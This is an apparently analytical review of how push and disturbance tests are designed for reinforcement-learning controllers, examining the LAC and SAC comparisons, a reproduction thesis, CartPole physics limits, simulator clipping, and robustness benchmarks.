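The paper's general discussion of horizons mentions that predictions further ahead are noisier. The training condition suggests another reason. LAC requires the average of L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c over its stored steps to be at most zero. If L is exactly the sum of the costs from step t to step t + N, moving forward one step drops the first cost and adds a new one at the end:

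L(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t) = c_{t+N+1} − c_t.

The condition then becomes

E[c_{t+N+1}] ≤ (1 − α₃)E[c_t].

So N sets a deadline for reducing the average cost. With α₃ = 0.1, the cost has to fall by 10 percent within 6 steps if N = 5, or within 21 steps if N = 20. At exactly these rates, it would halve in about 40 steps for N = 5 and about 140 for N = 20. After a push at step 100, only 150 steps remain.

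For the infinite horizon, the same calculation with a discount of 0.995 gives E[L] ≤ 180E[c]. If the cost never fell, L would be 200 times c. The condition therefore requires total future cost to be only about 10 percent lower than if nothing improved, so it only weakly requires quick recovery. These conditions are minimum requirements on an average, and a trained policy may do much better, but they give a plausible reason why a shorter horizon would produce faster corrections.

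The result also matters for the main CartPole comparison, where LAC used N = 5, the most robust of the five settings. Han and colleagues state that they tuned every algorithm for its best performance, but they do not say whether they used the push test in the tuning. SAC's discount factor is a comparable setting. A discount of 0.8 would give future costs a total weight of 5, close to a horizon of five steps. Testing SAC with such a discount would help separate the effect of the Lyapunov condition from that of a short horizon, but the paper does not report this test.

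A short horizon cannot explain all of these results, though, because LAC used the infinite horizon on HalfCheetah and Swimmer and still did clearly better than SAC on Swimmer.

Han and colleagues also found that LQR was more robust than SAC in the single-push experiment. One likely reason is that LQR applies the same formula in every state, so its correction grows with the error up to the motor's limit. A neural network has no such built-in rule for states it rarely visited in training. In 2019, however, SAC had done better than LQR over most of the grid of changed lengths and masses. The two papers used separately trained policies, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a controller's rank in a push test may not hold when the machine itself is changed.

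### Seconds or steps

Han and colleagues write that the pushes repeat "every 20 seconds". On the standard CartPole this can't be simulated time, because a step lasts 0.02 seconds and a 250-step episode would end after 5 seconds, before the first push. For even one push to occur, a step would have to last at least 0.08 seconds on CartPole and Swimmer, and 0.1 seconds on HalfCheetah.

The most likely meaning is every 20 steps. The same appendix gives the time of the single push as t = 100, which is clearly a step number. The gene network, another system in the paper, has a time step of 1, so a unit of time there is the same as a step. The authors may have carried the wording over from that system, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

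If the interval was 20 steps, a full CartPole episode contained about 12 pushes and a HalfCheetah episode about 10. On the standard CartPole, the pushes would then be 0.4 seconds apart, long enough for an uncorrected lean to grow about fivefold. A controller that had not nearly recovered from one push would probably fail at the next.

The meaning of the death rate also depends on the number of pushes. If a controller has a 95 percent chance of surviving each push, independently of the others, its death rate is 5 percent in a test with one push and about 46 percent in a test with 12. Without a reliable value for the interval between pushes, readers cannot convert one result into the other, even roughly.

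The 2020 paper also does not state how many steps each repeated push lasted, which determines the impulse. It gives the single push in newtons, while Han and colleagues in 2019 described all the units in their CartPole as dimensionless. In 2019 the force pushed the cart away from the centre, while in 2020 even the single push opposed the current command. Death rates at a magnitude of 100 are therefore not directly comparable between the two papers.

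### The policies removed before testing

Some SAC training runs in the 2020 experiments never produced a working controller. Han and colleagues excluded these policies "to make a fair comparison" and tested robustness and generalisation only on policies that had performed well in training.

The fairness argument is reasonable. A policy that drops the pole without a push will also drop it with one, so its failure is no evidence of how well it recovers. Removing such policies also makes the paper's claim for LAC harder to support. If three of ten SAC policies had failed to learn and the other seven died in 20 percent of trials, removing the three would lower the death rate LAC had to beat from 44 percent to 20 percent.

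But with the failed training runs excluded, the result applies only to SAC policies that have already passed a check on their training performance. That is useful to an engineer with a finished controller, because a failed run is easy to spot and discard. Someone choosing between algorithms also wants to know how often training fails, so for that purpose the failed runs should be counted.

The main weakness is that Han and colleagues report neither how many policies they removed on each machine nor the threshold for convergence. They probably removed few on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, because SAC and LAC had similar average training costs there and the paper describes SAC's failures to learn mainly for the gene networks. Still, a strict threshold could remove mediocre policies along with useless ones, and some of the mediocre ones might have recovered well. Publishing the results with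 and without the removed policies would have shown whether the removals mattered, with almost no extra work.

### Staa's reproduction

Staa set out to apply LAC to a robot arm driven directly by joint torques, where no position controller would absorb the disturbances. Differences between the published paper and its code took so long to resolve that the thesis became a reproduction study. Staa rewrote both algorithms in a newer programming framework and trained them on CartPole, FetchReach and two gene networks, but not on HalfCheetah or Swimmer.

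Several of the differences affect settings that could plausibly influence recovery from a push:

| Setting | Published paper | Authors' code |
|---|---|---|
| α₃, the strictness of the stability condition | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Horizon N | 5 | 2 |
| LAC policy network | two layers of 256 units | two layers of 64 units |
| Learning rate for the weight on the stability condition | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The code also treated the two algorithms differently. According to Staa, LAC made 80 updates for every 100 simulated steps, while SAC made 50. LAC's Lyapunov network also had one more layer than SAC's equivalent network. When Staa gave SAC the same layer, SAC improved slightly on CartPole and more on the gene networks, but not enough to overtake LAC on any task.

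The difference in α₃ matters most. During training, LAC multiplies its stability condition by a weight λ, which rises while the condition is violated and falls towards zero once it holds. The 2020 paper shows λ reaching zero on every task and treats this as confirmation that the stability guarantee is valid. With α₃ = 1.0, Staa could reproduce this only on FetchReach. The original code behaved similarly, and Staa concluded that the published value was probably a typographical error.

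Setting α₃ to 1.0 could hardly have worked, because the condition in the horizon formula then becomes E[c_{t+N+1}] ≤ 0, so the cost N + 1 steps later would have to be exactly zero. CartPole episodes begin with an error that no controller can remove in six steps. FetchReach may have been the exception because its cost is the distance to the target, which can get very close to zero.

The evidence favours the horizon given in the paper over the one in the code. Staa found that performance was worse and λ did not fully converge with N = 2, while N = 5 came close to the published results.

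With the settings resolved as well as possible, much of the training comparison held up. LAC and SAC both learned stable policies on all four tasks, with similar final costs. LAC had a slight advantage on the gene networks, and its advantage on FetchReach was clearer than in the original paper. SAC learned faster on CartPole than in the original paper. Staa tried 15 values of α₃ from 0.1 to 1.5, with five training runs each, and LAC's average final cost on CartPole stayed between about 29 and 34 across these values.

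On the gene network, the policies that met the paper's criterion for a valid guarantee, that λ reach zero, were the worst at the task. λ reached zero only with α₃ = 0.1 and 0.2, and these settings had by far the highest costs, about 724 and 321, compared with a typical cost of about 135 for the stricter settings.

LAC's policy objective may explain this. It has only two parts, one that keeps the policy's commands varied and one that enforces the stability condition. The cost affects the policy only through the second part, so once λ is near zero, training does almost nothing to reduce the cost further. With a strict condition that is never quite met, training continues to favor lower cost. This suggests that α₃ matters mainly because it sets how much weight training gives to reducing the cost, and less as part of a guarantee. It could affect recovery from pushes as much as the horizon does,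 even on CartPole, where it barely changed the final cost in training.

Staa did not test that, because the thesis does not repeat any of the robustness experiments. Staa attributes this to lack of time and calls it the most significant limitation for future work. The abstract and conclusion nevertheless describe the study as confirming LAC's benefits in stability and robustness, but the experiments confirm only that LAC can be rebuilt and that it learns about as well as SAC. The evidence for the lower death rates and the advantage on Swimmer still comes from the original experiments.

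### How later algorithms changed the test

Later Lyapunov-based algorithms have been tested on some of the same machines, but with different disturbances. The 2023 paper on optimal-time stability, which introduced the adaptive Lyapunov-based actor-critic algorithm (ALAC), uses a random disturbance every 50 steps in its HalfCheetah and Swimmer tests. This replaces LAC's torque, which always opposes the current command. A random disturbance sometimes acts in the same direction as the command, so it probably does less harm on average than an opposing one of the same size.

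The longer interval also makes the test easier. In the earlier example of a Lyapunov function that shrinks by 5 percent per step, lengthening the interval from 20 steps to 50 lowers the function's upper limit from about 1.56 times the effect of one push to about 1.08 times. The machine has almost completely settled before each new push, so ALAC's test is closer to a series of separate pushes than to a sustained disturbance, and its results aren't directly comparable with LAC's.

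The 2026 paper on finite-sample guarantees, by several of the researchers behind LAC, varied the cart's starting position instead of pushing the cart. This does not replace a push test, because a push changes the speeds, which the experiment kept close to zero. A controller could do well from every position tested and still fail after a hard push.

MSACL, a 2025 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for exponential stability. If it achieves this, its advantage should be greatest when there is little time between disturbances. The natural test would be to shorten the interval between pushes of a fixed size. The LAC experiments instead increased the size of the push at a fixed interval.

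## What the size, direction and timing of a push assume

The CartPole tests of 2019 and 2020 describe each push by a single number between 80 and 150, while the motor's limit is 20. Whether a machine can recover also depends on how long the push lasts, where it lands and what the machine is doing at that moment. CartPole's equations of motion show how much each of these matters.

### A push of 100 newtons

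Ian Danforth published a version of Gym's CartPole task that accepts continuous commands. In his code, the cart has a mass M of 1 kilogram, the pole has a mass m of 0.1 kilograms and a half-length l of 0.5 metres, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. Han and colleagues modified the same Gym task and state the same cart mass and a pole length of 0.5. The calculation below assumes that they also kept the same pole mass and time step. It uses their limits of 20 newtons for the motor and 20 degrees for the angle, rather than the 30 newtons and 12 degrees in Danforth's code.

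If the pole is upright and everything is at rest, a force F on the cart produces

angular acceleration of the pole = −F / (l[4(M + m)/3 − m])

acceleration of the cart = (F − ml × angular acceleration) / (M + m).

A force of 100 newtons gives the pole an angular acceleration of −146 radians per second squared and the cart an acceleration of 97.6 metres per second squared. After one step, which delivers an impulse of 2 newton-seconds, the cart moves at 1.95 metres per second and the pole rotates at 2.93 radians per second in the opposite direction.

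The policy first receives these speeds at the next step. Its best response is to push the cart back at full force so that the cart catches up with the falling pole. A force of 20 newtons decelerates the pole's rotation at about 29.3 radians per second squared, so stopping the pole takes 2.93/29.3 = 0.1 seconds, or five steps. In that time the pole leans by 2.93²/(2 × 29.3) = 0.146 radians, or 8.4 degrees. Gravity works against the motor and raises this to about 9 degrees.

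Without gravity, the largest lean is kJ²/(2F_max), where J is the impulse, F_max is the motor's limit and k is 1.46 for this cart and pole. Doubling the impulse therefore makes the pole lean about four times as far, while doubling the motor's limit halves the lean.

### The largest recoverable push

The episode ends when the pole reaches 20 degrees, so the hardest recoverable push is the one after which full motor force stops the pole exactly there. As the pole leans, gravity pulls harder on it and the cart's motion has less effect on its angle. The motor's deceleration of the pole falls from 29.3 radians per second squared when upright to 21.9 at 20 degrees, with an average of about 26. The fastest rotation that it can stop in time is therefore

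√(2 × 26 × 0.349) ≈ 4.26 radians per second.

Since 100 newtons produces 2.93, the limit is about 145 newtons for one step, or 2.9 newton-seconds. The track's length does not affect this limit, because the cart travels only about 0.2 metres before it turns back and has 10 units on each side.

The limit is slightly lower in Danforth's code. The code moves the pole through each step at the speed it had when the step began, so the motor's first correction affects the angle one step late. Worked through step by step, the code gives a lean of 10.5 degrees for a push of 100 newtons and a limit of about 138 newtons.

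The 2020 tests of LAC used pushes of up to 150 newtons. If they used these parameters and one-step pushes, no controller could have kept an upright, resting pole within 20 degrees at the top of that range. A comparison of algorithms should leave out failures there, because they would reflect physics and the episode's rules. The 2019 tests of RLAC stopped at 120 newtons, which is below both limits, so a policy that started from rest and failed could have recovered with different actions.

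The calculation can also be used to check the assumptions. If a policy regularly survived 150-newton pushes from rest, the simulation would have to differ from the one described here, perhaps in its time step or pole length.

With 20 newtons, the motor can in principle still catch a pole that leans well beyond 20 degrees. Without the angle limit and with enough track, the largest recoverable push would be roughly 200 newtons. The test counts pushes between 145 and 200 newtons as failures because of the angle limit its designers chose, even though the pole might not have hit the floor.

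The table gives the largest recoverable one-step push for several versions of the machine, calculated the same way as the 145 newtons. Each row changes one parameter.

| Change | Largest recoverable push |
|---|---|
| none | 145 newtons |
| angle limit of 12 degrees | 116 newtons |
| motor limit of 10 newtons | 97 newtons |
| motor limit of 40 newtons | 211 newtons |
| cart of 2 kilograms | 194 newtons |
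| pole half-length of 0.25 metres | 103 newtons |
| time step of 0.01 seconds | 291 newtons |

The Farama Foundation's official version uses the 12-degree limit, so returning to that standard rule would by itself put the top of the 2019 range out of reach. The row for the shorter pole matters because the descriptions of the pole's length are ambiguous. Han and colleagues call 0.5 the length of the pole, while a comment in Danforth's code identifies it as half the length. Rebuilding the test with a pole 0.5 metres long in total would put every push above 103 newtons out of reach, a little under half of the range from 80 to 120.

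### Reporting the size of a push

The same ratio of push force to motor limit can describe a much weaker push when the time step is shorter. The CartPole in ExcitingSystems' *Source code for exciting_environments.cart_pole.cart_pole_env* has a motor limit of 20 and a default time step of 0.0001 seconds. A one-step push of 100 newtons is five times the motor's limit, and the motor can cancel it in five steps. But the impulse is only 0.01 newton-seconds, which changes the velocity of the 2-kilogram machine's centre of mass by 5 millimetres per second, and almost any working controller would survive that.

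The effect of a push also depends on the machine's mass and motor strength. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole* describes a cart of 8 kilograms, a pole of 2 kilograms and a motor limit of 50. An impulse of 2 newton-seconds changes the speed of the cart and pole's combined centre of mass by 0.2 metres per second, compared with 1.8 on the lighter machine.

A more useful measure is J/F_max, the impulse divided by the motor's maximum force. This is the time the motor needs at full force to deliver an equal impulse in the opposite direction. For the 100-newton push, it is 0.1 seconds in the standard simulation, 0.04 seconds in MushroomRL's and 0.0005 seconds in ExcitingSystems'.

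How much that time matters depends on how fast the machine falls. On the standard CartPole, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.25 seconds, so a push that takes the motor 0.1 seconds to cancel is serious, though it would be minor on a machine that falls ten times more slowly. Where researchers can calculate the largest recoverable push, they could report each push as a fraction of it. The 2019 range of 80 to 120 newtons would then be about 55 to 83 percent of the limit, which is easier to interpret than calling it four to six times the motor's force.

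### Direction

On CartPole a push can go only left or right, but the rule for choosing the direction has varied between tests. The RLAC test pushed the cart away from the centre, and the LAC tests pushed against the controller's current command. The later ALAC test added random disturbances.

Pushing against the command has a justification for LQR. At each step, LQR chooses the command u that minimises Ru² + V, where R sets the price of using force and V is the future cost from the next state onward. At the minimum, a slightly larger command would cost as much in force as it saved in V, so V changes with force at a rate of −2Ru. If a push d lands in the same step, V changes by

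−2Rud + Sd²,

where S is a positive constant. The second term is the same for both directions. The first raises the cost when the push opposes the command and lowers it when the push agrees. For LQR on its own linear model, then, pushing against the command is the worst choice of direction, and the extra harm is proportional to the size of the command.

When the machine is at rest, the command u is close to zero and a push does equal harm in either direction. The sign of u then depends on small errors, or on chance if the policy draws its commands at random, so "against the command" is an arbitrary direction. A push against the command is a harsh test when the pole is already leaning and the motor is working hard to get the cart underneath it.

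Learned CartPole policies differ from this case because the cost function in these tests does not penalize force. With R equal to zero, the first term vanishes for an ideal controller using less than full force, so a small push does about the same harm in either direction. Direction matters most when the motor is at its limit, because the controller would otherwise apply more force.

Always pushing the cart away from the centre doesn't account for which way the pole is leaning. If the cart is to the right of the centre and speeding up towards it, the pole leans left, and a push to the right tips it further from upright. If the cart is slowing down as it nears the centre, the pole leans right, and the same push tips it back through upright. Once the cart has settled, small errors determine which side of the centre it is on, so the direction of the push becomes nearly arbitrary under this rule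 too.

Using a settled cart's position to set the push direction also means a policy that always comes to rest slightly to the right will always be pushed to the right. CartPole's physics is left-right symmetric, but a neural network's commands need not be, so the policy may handle pushes to the left much worse without the test revealing it.

Random directions avoid that bias and show typical performance, but they can miss the worst case. HalfCheetah has six motorised joints, so applying a torque of fixed size to each allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Ten pushes chosen at random have only about a 15 percent chance of including any particular combination.

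Researchers can try all of these pushes in a simulator. MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation explains that the physics engine, which HalfCheetah and Swimmer use, is deterministic and that a program can save a state and restore it exactly. Researchers could save the state just before the push, run both directions on CartPole or all 64 combinations on HalfCheetah, and record the worst outcome. With the policy's randomness switched off, the results would differ only because of the push. Training an adversary, such as RLAC's disturber with its cap of 5, becomes more attractive when there are too many possible pushes to test each one.

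### Joint torques and forces on the body

An extra torque on a HalfCheetah joint is a matched disturbance. It enters the equations in the same place as the command:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t + d_t).

If the controller received d in advance, it could command u − d and produce the planned motion exactly, provided that u − d stayed within the motor's range. In a push test, it doesn't receive d, and a one-step torque ends before its effects appear in the policy's observations, so the policy can only correct the resulting motion. Matching still helps because the motors can act directly on the joints that the disturbance set moving.

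A force on the torso is different because none of HalfCheetah's motors directly pushes the torso along the track or holds it up. Each motor applies equal and opposite torques to two parts of the body, so it cannot change the body's total momentum. To recover from a shove on the torso, the policy has to place a foot and push against the ground, so it can't reverse the change in speed while both feet are in the air.

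The usual HalfCheetah model weighs 14 kilograms. A horizontal force of 100 newtons on its torso for one 0.05-second step delivers an impulse of 5 newton-seconds and changes its speed by about 0.36 metres per second, more than a third of the target speed in the modified task. A joint torque has no equivalent immediate effect on the overall speed, so a controller's success against torques is weak evidence that it can withstand pushes.

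In CartPole, the point of contact makes a large difference. A push on the cart is matched, but the tap on the top of the pole that Glossop and colleagues used is not, because the hinge has no motor. By the equations of motion, a tap of impulse J makes the upright pole rotate at about 30.7J radians per second, compared with 1.46J for the same impulse on the cart. A force of about 5 newtons on the top for one step rotates the pole as fast as 100 newtons on the cart. A 20-newton motor can stop the pole within 20 degrees only if the tap is no more than about 7 newtons.

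### Clipping and units

Some simulators clip commands to the motor's range. If a tester adds the disturbance to the command before clipping, any force beyond that range is lost. The CartPole in aai-institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum* clips the command to 30 newtons before calculating the motion. If the controller was pushing the other way with up to 30 newtons, adding 100 newtons to its command would have the same effect as adding 60, because both totals would be clipped to 30. The death rate would stop rising as the stated push grew, and the policy would look more robust than it was.

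In Danforth's code, by contrast, the main function stops with an error if the command is outside the permitted range, but the function that calculates the motion accepts any force. A tester can add the push to the motor's force and pass the total to the second function, so that the push has its full effect.

MuJoCo can also clip a motor's input to its range while the simulation runs, if the limit is switched on, according to a comment in DeepMind's *MjActuator.cs* copied from the engine's documentation. On HalfCheetah the range is −1 to 1. If a joint's command is 0.5, an opposing disturbance of 1.5 brings the total to −1, and any larger disturbance has the same result. In general, for a command u, increasing an opposing disturbance beyond 1 + |u| has no further effect. The LAC tests on HalfCheetah used magnitudes of up to 2.0. Under clipping, that is the largest magnitude that could matter,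 and only for a motor already at full strength.

Clipping also makes a disturbance's effect depend on its direction. If the input is clipped to between -1 and 1 and the command is 0.8, an opposing disturbance can change the input by up to 1.8, but one in the same direction can change it by only 0.2. Random disturbances would therefore often be much weaker than opposing ones of the same stated size.

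A program can avoid the clipping in MuJoCo by applying a force or torque directly to a joint or to a body such as the torso. MuJoCo's viewer does the latter when someone drags the machine with a mouse. A torque applied directly to a joint is in newton-metres, but a motor command usually isn't, even though the Farama Foundation's table gives that as its unit. MuJoCo converts the command to a torque by multiplying it by a factor called the gear, which is 120 at the back thigh and 30 at the front foot in the usual HalfCheetah model.

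The effect of a disturbance of 2.0 depends on where it is applied. Adding it to the motor command could switch the back thigh's motor from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other. Applying it directly to the joint would add a torque of 2 newton-metres, less than 2 percent of what that motor can produce. Anyone repeating the test needs to know which method the original code used.

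Adding the push to the command can also distort the score. The standard HalfCheetah reward subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared commands, so if the program adds the push before calculating the reward, the controller is penalized for force it didn't use. The version with a target speed avoids this because its score depends only on speed.

### Duration in the simulator

"One step" can be an ambiguous duration for a push. In HalfCheetah, the policy acts every 0.05 seconds, but the physics engine calculates the motion in five steps of 0.01 seconds. A force applied for one of these shorter steps delivers a fifth of the impulse of the same force applied for the full 0.05 seconds.

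Forgetting to reset a force can have a larger effect, because MuJoCo keeps applying it until the program changes it. A force set at step 100 and never reset becomes a steady push for the rest of the run. A plot of the applied force over time would reveal the mistake.

### Timing

The 145-newton limit applies to a pole that is upright and still. The limit falls to about 101 newtons if the pole is already leaning 10 degrees in the direction the push will tip it, and rises to about 186 newtons if it is leaning 10 degrees the other way. A 120-newton push can therefore be impossible or fairly easy to recover from, depending on when it arrives.

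In the 2019 test the push always came at step 100, and the cart could start up to 5 units from the centre. With steps of 0.02 seconds and positions in metres, the controller had 2 seconds to bring the cart back, which isn't always enough. To accelerate the cart steadily, the controller has to keep the pole leaning in the direction of the acceleration, and the 20-degree limit allows only about 3.6 metres per second squared. A cart that starts at rest 5 metres away needs at least 2.4 seconds to reach the centre and stop, speeding up for half the distance and slowing down for the other half. Even with a helpful starting speed, a cart that starts more than about 4 metres out can't be at rest in the centre by step 100.

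If the starting positions were evenly spread, the cart was still moving when the push came in about a fifth of the episodes. Most of these carts would be slowing down, and the push away from the centre would tip their poles back through upright. A controller that returns the cart slowly may therefore have had an easier test in those episodes than one that had already settled. Recording the state just before each push would show how often this happened.

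Repeated pushes in the same direction can come too often for any controller to counter. A force of 100 newtons for one step in every 20 averages 5 newtons, a quarter of what the motor can supply, and the controller has to offset that average as it would a steady wind. At one push every five steps, the average is 20 newtons, which is all the motor can supply, and no controller can hold the cart in place. Pushes in alternating directions average out, so the difficulty of a given interval depends partly on how the test chooses directions.

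For a running robot, the interval between pushes also determines which parts of the stride the test covers. If a HalfCheetah policy repeats its stride every 5 time steps and is pushed every 20, every push arrives at the same point in the stride, perhaps when the back foot is on the ground. Under the same settings, a policy with a 7-step stride would be pushed at seven different points. The first policy might recover every time only because no push came at a point in the stride where it is weak.

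In practice, each push shifts the stride a little, so the pattern would be less regular. Pushing at random times would spread the pushes over the stride more reliably. Researchers could also record which feet were on the ground at each push and compare the outcomes, as some do when testing legged robots.

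## Experiments that compare impulses with other disturbances

A controller that survives a 100-newton push may not cope with a steady wind, a heavier cart or a faulty sensor. The LAC and RLAC experiments can't settle whether it would, because they used only pushes, apart from some tests with changed lengths and masses. Finding out requires testing the same trained policies against several kinds of disturbance.

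### Five disturbances on one cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used safe-control-gym, an open-source set of cart-pole and drone simulations by Yuan, Hall and colleagues that lets a tester disturb the machine's body, its commands or its observations. They trained PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP (a variant of RARL with a population of adversaries instead of one) to balance the pole. They then disturbed the body, commands and observations with each of five signals: white noise, a step, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave (which repeatedly climbs and then drops instantly) and a triangle wave (which climbs and falls at the same rate). The step and the impulse began two time steps into the run.

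For each disturbance, they chose a range of magnitudes that ran from harmless to more than any of the controllers could handle. Each time step earned a score of exp(−J), where

J = (x − x_goal)ᵀW_x(x − x_goal) + (u − u_goal)ᵀW_u(u − u_goal).

Here x is the state, u is the command, and the matrices W_x and W_u set how much each error counts. A perfect step scores 1 and a step with J = 5 scores less than 0.01. Glossop and colleagues averaged the scores over the steps of each run and then over 25 runs of up to 250 steps.

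This average can differ a lot from a death rate. Because it divides by the number of steps the run lasted, a policy that balances the pole perfectly for 100 steps and then drops it can outscore one that keeps it up slightly off centre for all 250 steps. Something like this may have happened with the sawtooth wave. SAC scored worst when the wave disturbed the commands, yet in replays of the sawtooth runs, RARL and RAP failed more often than SAC.

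Training used varied starting states, but every test run started from the same one. For an impulse, this means almost nothing could vary between runs at a given magnitude. If the policies' random draws were switched off, all 25 of those runs would have been identical.

### How the impulses compared

The table lists the algorithm that did best against each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Force on the pole | Commands | Observations |
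|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | no clear leader | RAP | PPO at high levels |
| Step | RARL, narrowly | PPO | PPO |
| Impulse | PPO | SAC, PPO and RARL, all ahead of RAP | hardly any effect |
| Sawtooth | RARL at low levels | PPO | all failed quickly |
| Triangle | much like the sawtooth | PPO | all failed even sooner |

Glossop and colleagues expected impulses to be easier than steps, because the controller does not have to adapt to a lasting force, but scores fell just as abruptly with impulses on the pole or the commands. The range of magnitudes was chosen separately for each test, so this result describes only the shape of the drop, and a controller may still tolerate a much larger impulse than step. An abrupt drop is also to be expected with a single starting state and a fixed push, because the pole recovers every time up to some magnitude and falls every time beyond it.

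An impulse on the observations did little harm even at very high magnitudes. A likely reason is the motor's limit, since the controller can respond to any wrong reading with at most full force for two steps. With the 20-newton motor of the LAC tests, that equals a 40-newton push on the cart for one step, little more than a quarter of the largest recoverable push. A sawtooth or triangle wave distorts the same readings for the whole run, and scores soon fell to nearly zero.

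The ranking of the four algorithms depended on the disturbance. RAP was the best against white noise in the commands and the worst against impulses in the commands. Overall, PPO and SAC did about as well as RARL and RAP, which were designed to be robust. The training curves average ten training runs per algorithm, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs used for the tests. Since most of the gaps were also small, some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

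### Force on the pole and force on the cart

Glossop and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust to disturbed commands than to forces on the body. Much of this difference comes from where the force acts. A disturbed command pushes the cart, while the external force pushes the top of the pole, where the same impulse tips the pole about 21 times as fast.

For a steady force, the difference is greater still. The motor can cancel a steady 5-newton push on the cart by pushing back with 5 newtons, and PPO's score stayed almost ideal up to that level. But the pole can balance a steady force on its top only by leaning into it. A 0.1-kilogram pole would have to lean 20 degrees to balance about 0.18 newtons and 64 degrees to balance 1 newton, so even a perfect controller would score badly in such a test.

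The paper is also inconsistent about where the force acts. In the main text it acts at the top of the pole, but in the supplement it acts at the pole's centre of mass, where the same impulse would tip the pole less than half as fast.

### Training with disturbances

Training with a disturbance does not necessarily make a policy more robust to it. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with various levels of white noise and tested each policy at every level. Policies trained without noise were almost always the best. Training with noisy forces on the pole helped slightly when the test noise was also high. Training with noisy commands made no clear improvement, and training with noisy observations ruined the policy. Even after two million steps, twice the original amount, PPO policies trained with noisy forces did worse than those trained without them.

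Glossop and colleagues suggest that the policy can't learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. Another explanation comes from control theory. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, adding white noise to the motion raises the cost but doesn't change the best controller. The cart-pole is close to linear near upright, so the noise may have made learning harder without changing which policy is best. Noise in the observations does change the best controller, which should then average several readings, but a policy that receives only the current reading can't.

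Varying the machine's physical parameters worked much better. The supplement to the same study includes domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new parameters for each training episode. The widest of its three ranges allowed pole lengths from 0.1 to 3.0 (usually 0.5) and cart masses from 0.1 to 4.0 (usually 1.0). The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the target.

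| Test | Plain PPO | Narrow range | Middle range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no disturbance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| lengths and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| lengths and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| noisy observations and commands | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

None of these policies was trained with taps, yet training on the widest range of pole lengths cut the tap error by a factor of about 14. It also slightly increased the error when nothing disturbed the machine. Unlike white noise, a change in pole length affects which controller is best, so the policy has to learn commands that work for many machines. Training with varied pole lengths probably also exposes the policy to larger leans.

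RARL showed a similar benefit, but its error without any disturbance increased much more. With one setting of the adversary's strength, its tap error was 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO, but its undisturbed error rose from about 0.2 to 3.0. RAP, which was trained against disturbed commands, did no better than PPO against mild command noise.

The supplement also tests two algorithms that maximise the average of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. One of these, WCPG, had a tap error of 8.3 when it averaged only the worst tenth of outcomes, and the error rose only to 10.2 when it averaged all of them. Most of its advantage over PPO must therefore come from something other than its focus on the worst outcomes, perhaps the SAC algorithm on which it is built.

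The results were different on a simulated drone following a circle half a metre in radius, so an algorithm's robustness on a cart-pole is a poor guide to its robustness on another machine. Domain randomisation had no clear advantage except when the drone was very light, and training with it never reached PPO's accuracy. RARL and RAP each beat PPO against the kind of disturbance they had trained with. RAAC, the other algorithm that concentrates on bad outcomes, was among the weakest on the cart-pole but did about as well as RARL and RAP on the drone.

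Other studies also disagree about training with disturbances. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), an algorithm that optimises for the worst machine in a set did better than domain randomisation. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that policies for the four-legged Laikago robot worked on hardware without randomised physics in training and withstood common perturbations. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) added torques to a humanoid's joints during training and found that the policies coped better with unfamiliar conditions in simulation and on the real robot. These torques depended on the robot's state, so they acted like a change in the machine, which may be why they helped where white noise had not.

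### Benchmarks with many kinds of disturbance

The cart-pole study covers one simple machine in detail. *Robust Gymnasium*, presented at ICLR 2025, offers more than 60 tasks. Its disturbances can change the observations, rewards, commands or environment. They can be random or chosen to do harm, and they can alter the machine itself or its surroundings. The HalfCheetah and Swimmer tasks allow all of these changes. *Robust Gymnasium* reports HalfCheetah experiments with noise in the state, commands and rewards, but it reports no scores for external forces on either task.

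The experiment closest to testing an external force varied the wind and gravity acting on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing conditions, did much worse in this test than in a steady environment. The experiment can't isolate the effect of wind, because gravity varied between its normal value and about twice that, while wind speed changed by only 20 percent either way. In the MuJoCo simulator, wind also has no effect unless the model gives the surrounding air a density or viscosity, and both are zero by default.

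Another Ant experiment disturbed PPO's commands every 50 steps, which resembles applying periodic impulses. The return fell further at each magnitude tested, from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.1. A disturbance of 0.01 on one command in 50 seems too small to matter, since PPO's own random draws usually change every command by far more. The benchmark used three training runs for each algorithm in single-robot tasks, so differences between runs may account for part of the pattern. As one would expect, disturbing the observations every 50 steps did more harm than disturbing them every 100.

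*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 17 robust algorithms, 6 standard ones and 273 test conditions. On a scale from 0 for roughly random behaviour to 100 for a good reference policy, the robust algorithms scored higher on average, by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the strongest. Its HalfCheetah tests changed gravity, body shape and motor strength but included no pushes.

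A force of 60 newtons pushed the torso of Hopper, a one-legged robot, in a random direction for 12 steps in every 250. Each step lasted 0.008 seconds, so one push delivered 5.76 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of the roughly 15-kilogram robot by about 0.4 metres per second. The main results average performance under the pushes with performance under four other changes to the dynamics, including weaker motors and random jolts to the state, so they do not show which algorithm handled pushes best.

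Chen and colleagues found that an algorithm's stated purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. SAC with domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics, ahead of RARL, which was designed for them. It also performed best when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains against false observations and has a memory of the last 100 steps, performed best against disturbances to both observations and commands. It trained for about five million steps, compared with one or two million for most of the others, so longer training may explain part of its lead.

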